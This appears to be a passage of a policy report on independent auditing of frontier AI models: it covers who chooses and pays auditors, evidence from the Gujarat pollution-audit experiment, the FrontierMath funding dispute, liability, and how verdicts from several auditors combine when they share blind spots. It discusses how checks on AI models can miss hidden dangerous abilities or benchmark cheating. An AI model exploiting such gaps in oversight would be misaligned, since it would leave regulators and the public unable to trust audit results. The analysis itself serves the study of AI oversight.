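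Reputation is also a poor safeguard if auditors' errors rarely come to light. A model's hidden tendency might cause no visible harm for years, and investigators might never trace a cyberattack to the model used in it. If clients choose the auditor and readers cannot tell good audits from bad ones, a reputation for leniency may be worth more to an auditor than one for accuracy.

Arthur Andersen had many clients, so by DeAngelo's reasoning it should have been among the most trustworthy auditors. The Enron scandal destroyed the firm, but the threat of such a penalty had not kept its audits of Enron honest. One likely reason is that the partners who handled those audits had far more at stake in that one client than the firm as a whole did.

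A licensed auditor also risks losing its licence. CNBC reports that California's governor signed two laws in September 2026 that may help with this. One establishes a framework for IVOs, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors who are hired and paid by the firms they audit comes from a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, Gujarat has required industrial plants that are likely to pollute heavily to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution in the plant's air and water, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

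The rules for auditors were strict on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

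The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a reformed system in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which was enough to cover the work.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These were called back-checks.
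- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500.

Late in the second year, the researchers also ordered back-checks at some plants audited under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found 59 per cent above it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

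The reform reduced such false reports by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the reformed system. So the improvement did not come merely from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Duflo and colleagues also found that, about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the comparison group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Limiting the influence of a few extremely polluted plants in the comparison group reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

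The experiment cannot show how much of this was due to central payment, because the researchers introduced it together with random assignment and back-checks. They also doubt that any of the three measures would work well alone. If nobody checked their work, auditors could take a higher fee without doing better audits. If plants still hired their own auditors, back-checks would be a weak deterrent, because a lenient auditor would still attract clients. And a randomly assigned auditor could not do the job properly for a fee that didn't cover the cost of the measurements.

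There is some evidence about two parts of the reform, accuracy pay and back-checks. Reported pollution rose sharply in the reformed group when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful. Auditors who had recently had a back-check at one of their plants under the old system also reported more accurately at such plants. But the researchers did not randomise accuracy pay or back-checks separately. The results therefore don't justify expecting an 80 per cent fall in false reports from a central fund for AI audits without back-checks.

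AI audits would also be harder to back-check than pollution audits. A second laboratory can measure the same pollutant at the same pipe, and a second team could rerun the 40 hacking tasks in the narrow claim about cyberattacks, but nobody can check a claim that the risk of catastrophe is "very low" by repeating a measurement. Gujarat's regulator was also willing to act on bad results. In the year before the experiment, about one plant in ten had its water or electricity cut off, whereas an unfavourable audit in Illinois will have no automatic effect.

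### Auditors' private judgements

Many of Gujarat's auditors made up numbers. An AI auditor is more likely to give the developer the benefit of the doubt on a difficult judgement. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) studied something closer to this in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*. They gave 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms five cases that the accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half the auditors read that the company in question had hired them, and the other half read that an outside investor had.

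Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those working for the investor. If the role made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time. The auditors' own valuations also leaned towards the company, but not by a statistically significant amount. The effect is modest, but the auditors were under little pressure, since the client was imaginary and no fee was at stake. They may also have been unusually careful, because they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen and their consent forms had "Auditor independence and bias" in the title.

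In a second experiment, Moore and colleagues put 112 members of the public into groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each, to negotiate over a fictional company. After advising their clients, the advisers privately gave their honest estimates of the company's value, and earned a bonus if they came close to the estimate of a panel of experts. The experts valued the company at $14 million, while sellers' advisers valued it at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Both groups of advisers said their role had changed their estimates by less than $1 million on average, so they seem to have largely believed their own biased figures.

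The form of payment made no significant difference to these private estimates. Advisers on a flat fee were biased, as were those who shared in their client's gains or hoped for future business. In a third experiment, getting to know the client, rather than never meeting them, made no significant difference either. So thinking of the developer as the client may be enough to bias an auditor, in which case a flat fee will not remove the bias.

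I would not put much weight on the payment result, because only 56 advisers were divided among the three forms of pay, too few to reliably detect a moderate effect.

 

The Gujarat auditors did change their behaviour when their terms changed, although the reform also changed whom they answered to.

Disclosing a conflict may not help much. According to a summary on Management And Accounting Web, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued in an earlier article that investors cannot accurately allow for a conflict that an auditor discloses, and that disclosure could even make the auditor more biased. Disclosing every verdict seems more useful, because the hospital can revise its estimate when it learns that two auditors rejected a claim. The hospital would find it much harder to decide how far to discount a report from an auditor whose parent company sells the developer's software.

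### Credit ratings and audit fees

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite two relevant studies. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that two agencies gave the same companies, one paid by the borrowers and the other by investors. The difference was greater where the borrower-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of complex bundles of debt. The team that monitored these products judged them more accurately than the more commercially minded team that rated them, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

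Both studies suggest that commercial interests influenced ratings, but neither documented a borrower discarding an unfavourable one. Benmelech and Dlugosz came closer to measuring shopping for ratings in *The Credit Rating Crisis* (2009), which found that securities rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded. This would be expected if issuers had shown investors only their best rating, though weaker securities may have attracted fewer ratings for other reasons. In 2008 the agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for their ratings upfront, which makes an agency's fee less dependent on whether the issuer likes the result.

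Research on auditors' fees is more mixed. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) found little support for this after adjusting for company performance. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no significant link between non-audit fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a company might fail.

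These studies are hard to interpret because nobody sets fees at random. A high fee may make an auditor more dependent on a client, but it may also pay for more work or reflect a more complicated company. The mixed results are therefore much weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, and they do not show that fees are harmless.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over a developer's funding in AI concerns FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems that the non-profit Epoch AI announced in November 2024. The following month, OpenAI said its o3 model had solved just over 25 per cent of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2 per cent, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch AI revealed only around then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

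An Epoch AI contractor complained about this in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports the post's claim that the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the problems did not know of OpenAI's involvement. Most believed that only Epoch AI would use their work.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still completing for independent testing of models. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the funding publicly. It had asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. However, Epoch AI was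 responsible for not telling the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor, because the contract had not prevented it from doing so.

This was a serious conflict of interest, but it does not prove that the score was wrong. A developer with the answers could train a model on them, but nobody has shown that OpenAI did so. Epoch AI also kept the right to test any model on the problems and publish the results. But people who saw the score in December could not rule out cheating, and most did not know they had any reason to consider it.

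In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, admits that OpenAI's exclusive access to FrontierMath has "diminished confidence" in the scores of OpenAI's models. Epoch AI has promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks, offer AI companies equal access, and name the funders to contributors and the public. Our World in Data, which publishes FrontierMath scores, now mentions OpenAI's funding alongside them. But in June 2025 OpenAI was still the only AI company with access to FrontierMath, including a harder set of problems that was about to come out. Epoch AI still does paid work for AI companies, including Google, and publishes a list of its partners.

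### Evaluators with and without developers' money

METR has gone further than most evaluators to avoid developers' money. It accepts no funding from AI companies, and no donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It relies on donors, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It also promises to disclose any conflicts it cannot remove. METR has still been able to raise money under this policy, and CNBC reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024.

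METR still has to compete for staff with the companies it assesses because, as Barnes explains in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, it needs people who understand the latest safety research. Infobae notes that several of METR's main funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on research into AI risks. Such donors might reward alarming findings, while METR's need for access encourages it to be lenient, and there is no reason to expect the two pressures to cancel out.

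METR's three reviews for Anthropic do not settle whether being hired and paid by the developer biases auditors. The reviews mix agreement with criticism, and either an unbiased auditor or a slightly lenient one might have written them.

Accenture's position is different because Anthropic pays it directly. Anthropic justified this by saying that the work was urgent and that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* reports that many smaller evaluators also have commercial relationships with companies they might assess, and that the field has no shared definition of independence. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that being purely independent is "nearly impossible" at present.

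### What it would take to prove bias in AI audits

An auditor can have a conflict of interest without giving biased verdicts. Accenture has a conflict, but it has not yet published any verdicts on Anthropic, so there are none to check for bias. To prove bias, researchers would have to compare auditors' verdicts with the truth, as the back-checks did in Gujarat, or with the verdicts of auditors who work on different terms.

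Detecting this bias in AI audits would take more audits than frontier AI is likely to produce soon. Suppose that auditors chosen and paid by developers wrongly pass 30 per cent of false claims, and other auditors 20 per cent. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 290 false claims in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Detecting an effect as large as the one in Gujarat would still take about 35 in each group. Because there are so few frontier developers, lawmakers will have to judge the auditee-pays model mainly by its record in other industries. That record is bad enough to justify trying an alternative.

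## Who else could choose and pay the auditors?

Choosing an auditor and paying for one are separate decisions, although AI developers usually make both. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, can order an independent review of a firm it regulates. Either the regulator or the firm appoints the reviewer, but the firm always pays. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses this and other examples to argue that AI companies should pay for their audits without choosing the auditors. Several of its authors work for evaluation organisations, which would gain if companies had to fund audits.

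Who chooses the auditor probably matters more than who pays. An auditor appointed by a regulator has little reason to please the developer, even if the developer pays, as long as it cannot withhold the fee. But if the developer chooses the auditor, the auditor still has to please the developer to get the next job, even when a charity pays.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
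| Usual arrangement, with or without extra safeguards | Developer | Developer |
| Random assignment from an accredited pool | A draw run by a regulator or another outside body | Developer or a fund |
| Pooled industry fund | The fund | Developers, voluntarily |
| Levy | A regulator or separate administrator | Developers, by law |
| Payment by insurers | Insurer | Insurer, which can recover the cost through premiums |
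| Payment by large customers | Customer | Customer |
| Philanthropy | Auditor offers its services; developer decides whether to give access | Donors |
| Direct government testing | Government does the work itself | Taxpayers, industry fees or both |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues declined to recommend a payment model because there was so little evidence on the alternatives. They wanted progress towards one by the end of the year, but the White House accord has since left the developer to decide who audits it and how the auditor is paid.

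### Assigning auditors from a pool

Suppose there are five accredited auditors. Four of them wrongly pass 10 per cent of false claims, and the fifth wrongly passes 80 per cent. A developer with a false claim will hire the fifth if it can, and has an 80 per cent chance of a false pass. If a regulator draws the auditor at random, the chance falls to

(4 × 10% + 80%) / 5 = 24%

The lenient auditor also stops getting extra work for being lenient. But it still accounts for two thirds of the remaining false passes, so whoever accredits the pool must be able to find and remove it.

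A pure lottery would sometimes send a biologist to check a claim about cyberattacks. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, suggest appointing firms from a pool according to their expertise. Kalkar and colleagues would have auditors submit plans for each job. A committee would check the auditors' competence, security and staffing before comparing costs. If several auditors qualified, the committee would rotate the work among them or hold a competition. The developer could object to an auditor over a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications.

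A developer's right to object to an auditor is fair, but in a small field it could let the developer choose its own auditor. If only three firms can test a model's hacking ability, a developer that successfully objects to two of them gets the third.

Whoever chooses the auditors also has no established pool to draw from. California's new law lets organisations earn official designation as IVOs, but it doesn't require any developer to use one. Brown told Fathom that the field should build accreditation first, because clients cannot tell which firms can do the work.

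### A pooled fund or a levy

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund that would select assessors and pay them with developers' money. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and the Frontier Model Forum would help to start it. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For the largest companies, that share came to roughly $10 million to $50 million in 2025. Even a $10 million contribution would pay for up to ten AAL-2 audits a year at Brundage and colleagues' prices.

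A developer can stop contributing to a voluntary fund after a verdict it dislikes. Meta partly solved this problem for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts, by funding it through an irrevocable trust. The trust initially received $130 million over six years. Meta cannot take that money back, but the board still relies on Meta for more.

Kalkar and colleagues therefore want a legally required levy on developers. A fund administrator would collect the money, assign the auditors and pay them, and neither developers nor auditors would help to govern the fund. The administrator would keep a protected reserve for repeat tests, which neither the developers nor the original auditor could block. Auditors would receive their fees as they reached agreed milestones, such as handing over evidence that others could inspect. They would get no bonus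 for a favourable result, nor for finding more faults, since a bonus for faults would reward false alarms.

Kalkar and colleagues cite two American precedents, but neither matches exactly. Public companies pay a compulsory fee to support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees their auditors, but they still hire the auditors themselves. Drug companies pay fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products, but the agency makes the decision itself. The central pool in Gujarat is a closer match, although it was combined with random assignment and back-checks.

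A levy would also make every auditor dependent on one customer, the administrator. If the administrator came to favour a particular test, auditors who wanted work would learn to use it, and they would all miss the problems that test can't detect. The administrator could reduce this risk by paying for competing methods, and Kalkar and colleagues propose setting aside part of the fund for new methods and new entrants.

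### Insurers, customers and donors

Insurers have paid for safety inspections before. Koivula and Tlaie describe how more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person. The association grew into the first of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. An insurer that must pay for an accident has good reason to want an accurate inspection, so Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers deserves particular attention.

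But an insurer cares only about the losses it covers. Suppose a more thorough audit costs an extra $1 million and reduces the chance of a $10 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. It prevents $10 million of harm on average, so it is worth buying. But if the developer's policy pays out at most $100 million, the audit saves the insurer only $100,000 on average, so the insurer will not buy it.

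Koivula and Tlaie accept that the scale of AI risks makes insurance difficult, and they want strong liability laws so that developers have more reason to invest in rigorous independent evaluations. Insurers have asked governments to let them exclude AI risks from policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide on these requests quickly, and to require frontier developers that sell to governments to have insurance that explicitly covers AI risks.

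Large customers could pay instead. A hospital, for example, wants to know whether the model is dangerous and gains nothing from a false pass. But a $1 million audit is expensive for one hospital, and if a hundred hospitals agreed to share the cost, each would do better to drop out and read the published result for free. A customer may also care little about harm to people outside its own business, and it cannot make the developer open its records unless it can credibly threaten to buy elsewhere. Governments are the obvious customers to take this role, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing contracts.

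Donors already support much of this work, including METR's. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. Donors can also have their own interests. AVERI, the institute Brundage started to promote independent audits, had raised $7.5 million of its $13 million target when it launched, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Its donors include the AI Underwriting Company, which could gain from a larger market for audits. They also include employees of leading AI companies, whose money METR would refuse. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum post, recommends that no evaluator depend on a single funder and that AI companies hold no seats on evaluators' boards. This would help, but even an auditor with many donors needs the developer's permission to see an unreleased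 model.

### Testing by governments

Governments could do the testing themselves, as AISI already does in Britain. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, most of them American, for things such as aircraft, medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Public bodies did more of the auditing where the information was sensitive, claims were expensive to verify, the risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. They also did more in industries dominated by a few companies.

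In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in designing audits, collecting evidence and judging it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body checks only the auditors. Stein and colleagues think frontier AI has much in common with the more dangerous industries. They recommend that governments take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. Private firms under public oversight could handle black-box tests and audits of security and governance.

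Stein and colleagues compared who audits in each industry but did not measure how well the audits work, so their comparison is weak evidence that government testing would be more accurate. The argument about sensitive information is stronger, because a developer may reasonably prefer to show its model's weights to one government body rather than to several private firms.

Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of staff for this. They would pay for the work with public money and industry fees. Kalkar and colleagues warn that government bodies are exposed to political shifts, funding restrictions and salary caps. A government may also have its own reasons to want a favourable verdict, for instance if its armed forces use the model.

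### Safeguards that leave the developer paying

If developers keep choosing and paying their auditors, rules can still limit the harm. AEF-1 is a voluntary standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members include METR, SecureBio and Transluce. It covers evaluators' access and resources, conflicts of interest, control over their own analysis, openness about methods and results, and protection of sensitive information.

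SecureBio, which helped to write the standard, has explained how it applies these rules. It accepts developers' money to cover the costs of some assessments, but never if any of the funding depends on the results. It states in each public report whether it received funding. Developers can read the report before publication and point out confidential business information, but they cannot redact unfavourable findings. If SecureBio redacts anything, it says whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions.

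AEF-1 therefore allows a developer to choose and pay its evaluator. Its publication terms are much better than those METR had for GPT-5.6 Sol, but a developer can hire an evaluator that does not follow the standard. Firmer rules may come from the European Commission, which in mid-2026 invited experts to a workshop on the independence and qualifications of evaluators working for AI developers.

Another safeguard is to cap the share of an auditor's revenue from any one client. Brundage and colleagues note that in other industries, concern typically starts at 10 or 15 per cent. A specialist that audited all six signatories of the White House accord for equal fees would get almost 17 per cent of its revenue from each, exceeding both thresholds. It would need seven equal clients to stay under 15 per cent. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors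 could also take on other kinds of client.

Cooling-off periods stop people from moving straight from a developer to its auditor, or back. They make it harder for a developer to reward a lenient auditor with a job, but they also keep out people who know how the newest models work. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks as subcontractors, while someone without such ties leads the audit. The lead auditor could be a front for the subcontractor, which is partly why Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to sign the findings.

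Under rotation, a developer has to change its auditor after a set period, as companies listed in the United Kingdom must. Koivula and Tlaie favour this because long partnerships can make an auditor dependent on its client. However, Gujarat's old rules limited an audit firm to three years at the same plant, and false reports were still common. Rotation may even help a developer shopping for a favourable opinion, since each change lets it pick a more lenient auditor. It would work better if an outside body chose the successor and the developer could not dismiss an auditor early.

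Kalkar and colleagues would also ban auditors from selling advice or repairs to the companies they assess, as American law bans financial auditors from selling certain other services to their clients. This would remove a common source of the self-review threat. It might not cover Accenture's promotion of Anthropic's tools to other businesses, because in that case Accenture is not advising Anthropic. A useful ban would have to cover any significant business of the auditor's that depends on the developer's success.

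Brundage and colleagues recommend public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. The hospital may not know how to interpret an entry, but a regulator that assigns auditors could use the register to exclude anyone with a serious conflict of interest before the work begins.

### Should auditors be liable for mistakes?

Auditors worry that a developer might sue them for probing its model without permission, or that people harmed by a model might sue them for wrongly approving it.

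Protection from developers is easier to justify, because a researcher who finds a dangerous flaw and reports it responsibly has done the public a service. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that researchers who probe models risk legal threats or losing their access, which has led to calls for legal protection for evaluators, known as a "safe harbour". Brundage and colleagues would protect such work if the auditor follows established good practice.

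Protecting auditors from lawsuits by victims is harder to justify. Fathom argues that auditors now face open-ended liability because the law barely settles who is responsible when an approved system causes harm. Fathom says this discourages firms from entering the market. Chowdhury has called legal protection one of the most useful things lawmakers could offer. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, would make IVOs immune from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

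A hypothetical auditor earns $1 million for checking a model that could cause $1 billion of harm. After the usual tests, there is a 0.6 per cent chance that the auditor has missed a flaw that will cause this harm. One more test would cost $200,000 and cut the chance to 0.5 per cent. It would prevent $1 million of harm on average, so the auditor ought to run it.

- If the auditor is immune, it saves $200,000 by skipping the test, and only its conscience, its reputation or its licence gives it a reason not to.
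- If the auditor must pay for any harm it failed to foresee, it should run the test. But it would still expect to pay $5 million in damages on average, five times its fee, so it would probably turn the job down.
- If the auditor must pay only when it was careless, it can run the test, owe nothing and keep most of its fee.

Liability for carelessness therefore looks best, but it has two problems. First, a court has to know what a careful audit involves, and auditors of frontier AI have not agreed on that. Second, a small firm cannot pay $1 billion. If it owns only $20 million, it risks an average loss of $120,000 by skipping the test, which is less than the test costs. Lawmakers could require auditors to carry substantial insurance, which would give insurers a reason to insist on the test. Brown wants insurance designed for AI auditors, but Fathom reports that insurers have little basis for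 pricing it while the law is so unclear.

The threat of losing a licence can keep auditors careful without lawsuits. The threat is less convincing when there are few auditors, because a regulator that removes one of three qualified auditors may leave developers unable to get their required audits on time. Victims also get no money when an auditor loses its licence. This matters more under Connecticut's pilot, where companies that pass verification can use it to support their defence in civil cases. If a state allowed that defence and also gave auditors immunity, victims might struggle to recover anything from the developer or the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want legal protections that avoid such a gap, but the immunity in the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act seems too broad to do so.

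### Too few experts

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20, while AISI reported more than 100 technical staff.

More money will not quickly solve this. If six developers each paid $10 million to $50 million a year into Koivula and Tlaie's fund, it would receive $60 million to $300 million a year. With 300 specialists to hire, that is $200,000 to $1 million each. The fund might at first increase salaries more than the number of audits, although higher salaries could help auditors compete with developers for staff.

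Many of the experts also own shares in developers, which they cannot easily sell while the companies remain private. Under AEF-1, as Kalkar and colleagues describe it, people should not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family directly own its shares. Brundage and colleagues would allow such people to take part if they disclosed their shares and did not lead the audit.

The stricter rule seems practical. Suppose 150 of 300 specialists each own shares in one of six developers, 25 per developer. Excluding them only from audits of the developer they own shares in would leave 275 people available for each audit, while excluding them from every audit would leave 150. However, under the narrower exclusion, someone who owns shares in OpenAI could audit Anthropic and might gain from an unfavourable report. Such people should at least disclose their shares and not lead the audit.

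Public registers, bans on consulting and fees that do not depend on results can also work with a small pool of auditors, because they exclude few people. Revenue caps of 10 or 15 per cent, long cooling-off periods and frequent rotation could leave some developers with no qualified auditor. Assignment by an outside body can work with only a few firms, if at least two can do the job and the developer cannot veto them.

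In the longer run, the field needs more people. Brundage and colleagues suggest that large professional firms work with specialist evaluators, which would combine auditing experience with knowledge of AI. Kalkar and colleagues propose certifying individuals through practical tests, some hidden in ordinary work so that evaluators don't know when they are being tested. Forensic laboratories already use proficiency tests.

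A larger pool of auditors would also help because, as Kalkar and colleagues warn, many evaluators share social networks with developers' staff and think about AI risks in similar ways. No payment rule can fix this, since an auditor who owns no shares in the developer and is paid from a public fund could still overlook the same danger as the people who built the model.

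## Should all auditors have to agree, or only a majority?

Suppose three auditors check the developer's claim about cyberattacks, and two approve it while the third rejects it. The claim fails if all three have to approve it, but passes if a majority is enough. If it passes, the hospital may never hear that the third auditor rejected it. Both rules are k-of-n rules, under which a claim passes if at least *k* of *n* auditors approve it.

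Frontier developers have not yet needed a rule for combining auditors' verdicts, because American law does not require a second verdict and METR wrote its attestations alone. Nobody has measured how often AI auditors are wrong. The arguments for requiring unanimity or only a majority therefore come from arithmetic, theories about committees and juries, and a few experiments, none on a real AI audit.

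### Three auditors, three rules

Let *a* be the chance that any one auditor approves a claim. If the auditors judge independently, the chance that at least *k* of them approve is

Σ C(*n*, *j*) × *a*ʲ × (1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, added up from *j* = *k* to *j* = *n*

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* auditors out of *n*. Each term is the chance that exactly *j* auditors approve. With three auditors there are three ways to get exactly two approvals and one way to get three, so a claim wins a majority with probability 3*a*²(1 − *a*) + *a*³.

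Now suppose that each auditor approves 90 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones. These figures are invented, but they show how much the rule matters:

| Rule | True claims that pass | False claims that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One auditor working alone | 90% | 20% |
| All three must approve | 72.9% | 0.8% |
| Two of three must approve | 97.2% | 10.4% |
| One approval is enough | 99.9% | 48.8% |

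Unanimity almost eliminates false passes, but it raises false alarms from 10 per cent to 27 per cent. A majority makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single auditor. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, explained why in 1785. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more reliable than one voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. A majority of nine such auditors would pass only 2 per cent of false claims and reject 0.1 per cent of true ones. The last row of the table shows the error rates when a developer can seek several opinions and hide the rejections.

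### How the costs of the two errors pick the rule

In economics, *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) showed that the way an organisation combines its members' judgements affects which mistakes it makes. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) derived the best *k* for a committee from how often members make each kind of error, how costly each error is, and how many of the proposals before the committee are bad.

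For audits, let *f* be the share of claims that are false, and let *H* and *A* again be the harms of a false pass and a false alarm. Costs and share then combine into one number:

β = *fH* / ((1 − *f*)*A*)

This is the harm from passing every false claim divided by the harm from rejecting every true one. The best rule is the one that maximises the share of true claims that pass minus β times the share of false claims that pass. With the three auditors in the table:

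- if β is above 2.53, all three should have to approve;
- if β is between 0.07 and 2.53, a majority should be enough;
- if β is below 0.07, one approval should be enough.

If one claim in ten is false, β exceeds 2.53 when a false pass is more than about 23 times as harmful as a false alarm. If one claim in a hundred is false, a false pass has to be more than about 250 times as harmful. Two people who agree about how bad a cyberattack on a hospital would be can therefore disagree about which rule to use because one trusts developers more.

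For a claim with such severe consequences, unanimity looks like the best of the three rules. If a false pass is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm and one claim in ten is false, β is 11. But if half of the claims were false, β would be 99. Above about 91, even three approvals are not enough to justify passing a claim, so the least harmful policy would be to reject every such claim until auditors became more accurate. Sah and Stiglitz leave this case out because they assume that some rule is worth using.

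They also find that a larger committee should require more approvals, but the number should grow more slowly than the committee. If β is 11 and there are five auditors, the best rule is to require four approvals. This passes 91.9 per cent of true claims and 0.7 per cent of false ones, both better than the rates for three auditors who must all agree. A true claim can still pass if one auditor mistakenly rejects it, and four auditors are unlikely to miss the same problem independently.

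Two more auditors at AAL-2 would cost roughly another $2 million, and few are available to hire. A cheaper rule would be to start with three auditors and add two more only if exactly one of the three rejects the claim. Both of the added auditors would then have to approve it. This rule passes 92.6 per cent of true claims and 1.2 per cent of false ones. It would require the extra pair for about a quarter of true claims and a tenth of false ones.

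Sah and Stiglitz assume that members can tell each other only "yes" or "no". Auditors write long reports, and the reasons in them can matter much more than the vote count. If one auditor gets the model to carry out a new kind of attack on the agreed terms, and the others can repeat it, then the claim is false, even if two other teams had already spent a month looking for an attack and found none. Counting votes makes sense only when auditors still disagree after examining each other's evidence.

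### Shared blind spots

These figures assume that the auditors make their mistakes independently. But they may make the same mistakes if they use the same published test, rely on the same answers from the developer or lack the same information. The three outside reviewers of gpt-oss, for example, all worked from OpenAI's early draft and shared a question-and-answer session.

Suppose that in 10 per cent of false claims, a shared blind spot fools all three auditors at once. To keep each auditor's own error rate at 20 per cent, suppose that each one independently misses a ninth of the remaining false claims, which accounts for the other 10 percentage points. No auditor has become less accurate, but the panel has:

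| Rule | False claims that pass if errors are independent | False claims that pass with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| All three must approve | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| Two of three must approve | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| One approval is enough | 48.8% | 36.8% |

Under unanimity, false passes become more than twelve times as common. More signatures hardly help. If γ is the share of false claims that fool everyone and *q* is each auditor's chance of missing one of the others, the chance that *n* auditors all approve a false claim is

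γ + (1 − γ)*q*ⁿ

which never falls below γ, however large *n* is. Engineers use this kind of model for backup systems that can fail from a common cause. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply it to AI agents that audit other AI agents. They point out that one auditor with different weaknesses can be worth more than any number with the same ones. In the example, two auditors with no shared blind spot would pass 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of false claims, while a thousand auditors with the shared blind spot would still pass 10 per cent.

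They also give a formula for how many independent opinions a panel is really worth. If ρ is the correlation between any two auditors' misses, *n* auditors are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In the example ρ is about 0.44, so three auditors are worth about 1.6, and no panel could be worth more than 2.25. The formula measures how much the panel's average error varies, so it does not directly give the rate of false passes, but it is a useful warning against counting signatures.

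Real panels can be even less diverse than this. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes. That matters for human auditors too, because they increasingly use AI to read test transcripts. Three audit firms that rely on the same model to look for cheating may all miss whatever that model misses.

Removing everything that auditors have in common would not make them fully independent. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Ghanem and Al-Bander describe, programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance. Later theorists attributed this to some inputs being hard for everyone. A well-hidden dangerous ability may likewise be hard for every auditor to find, whatever tests they use.

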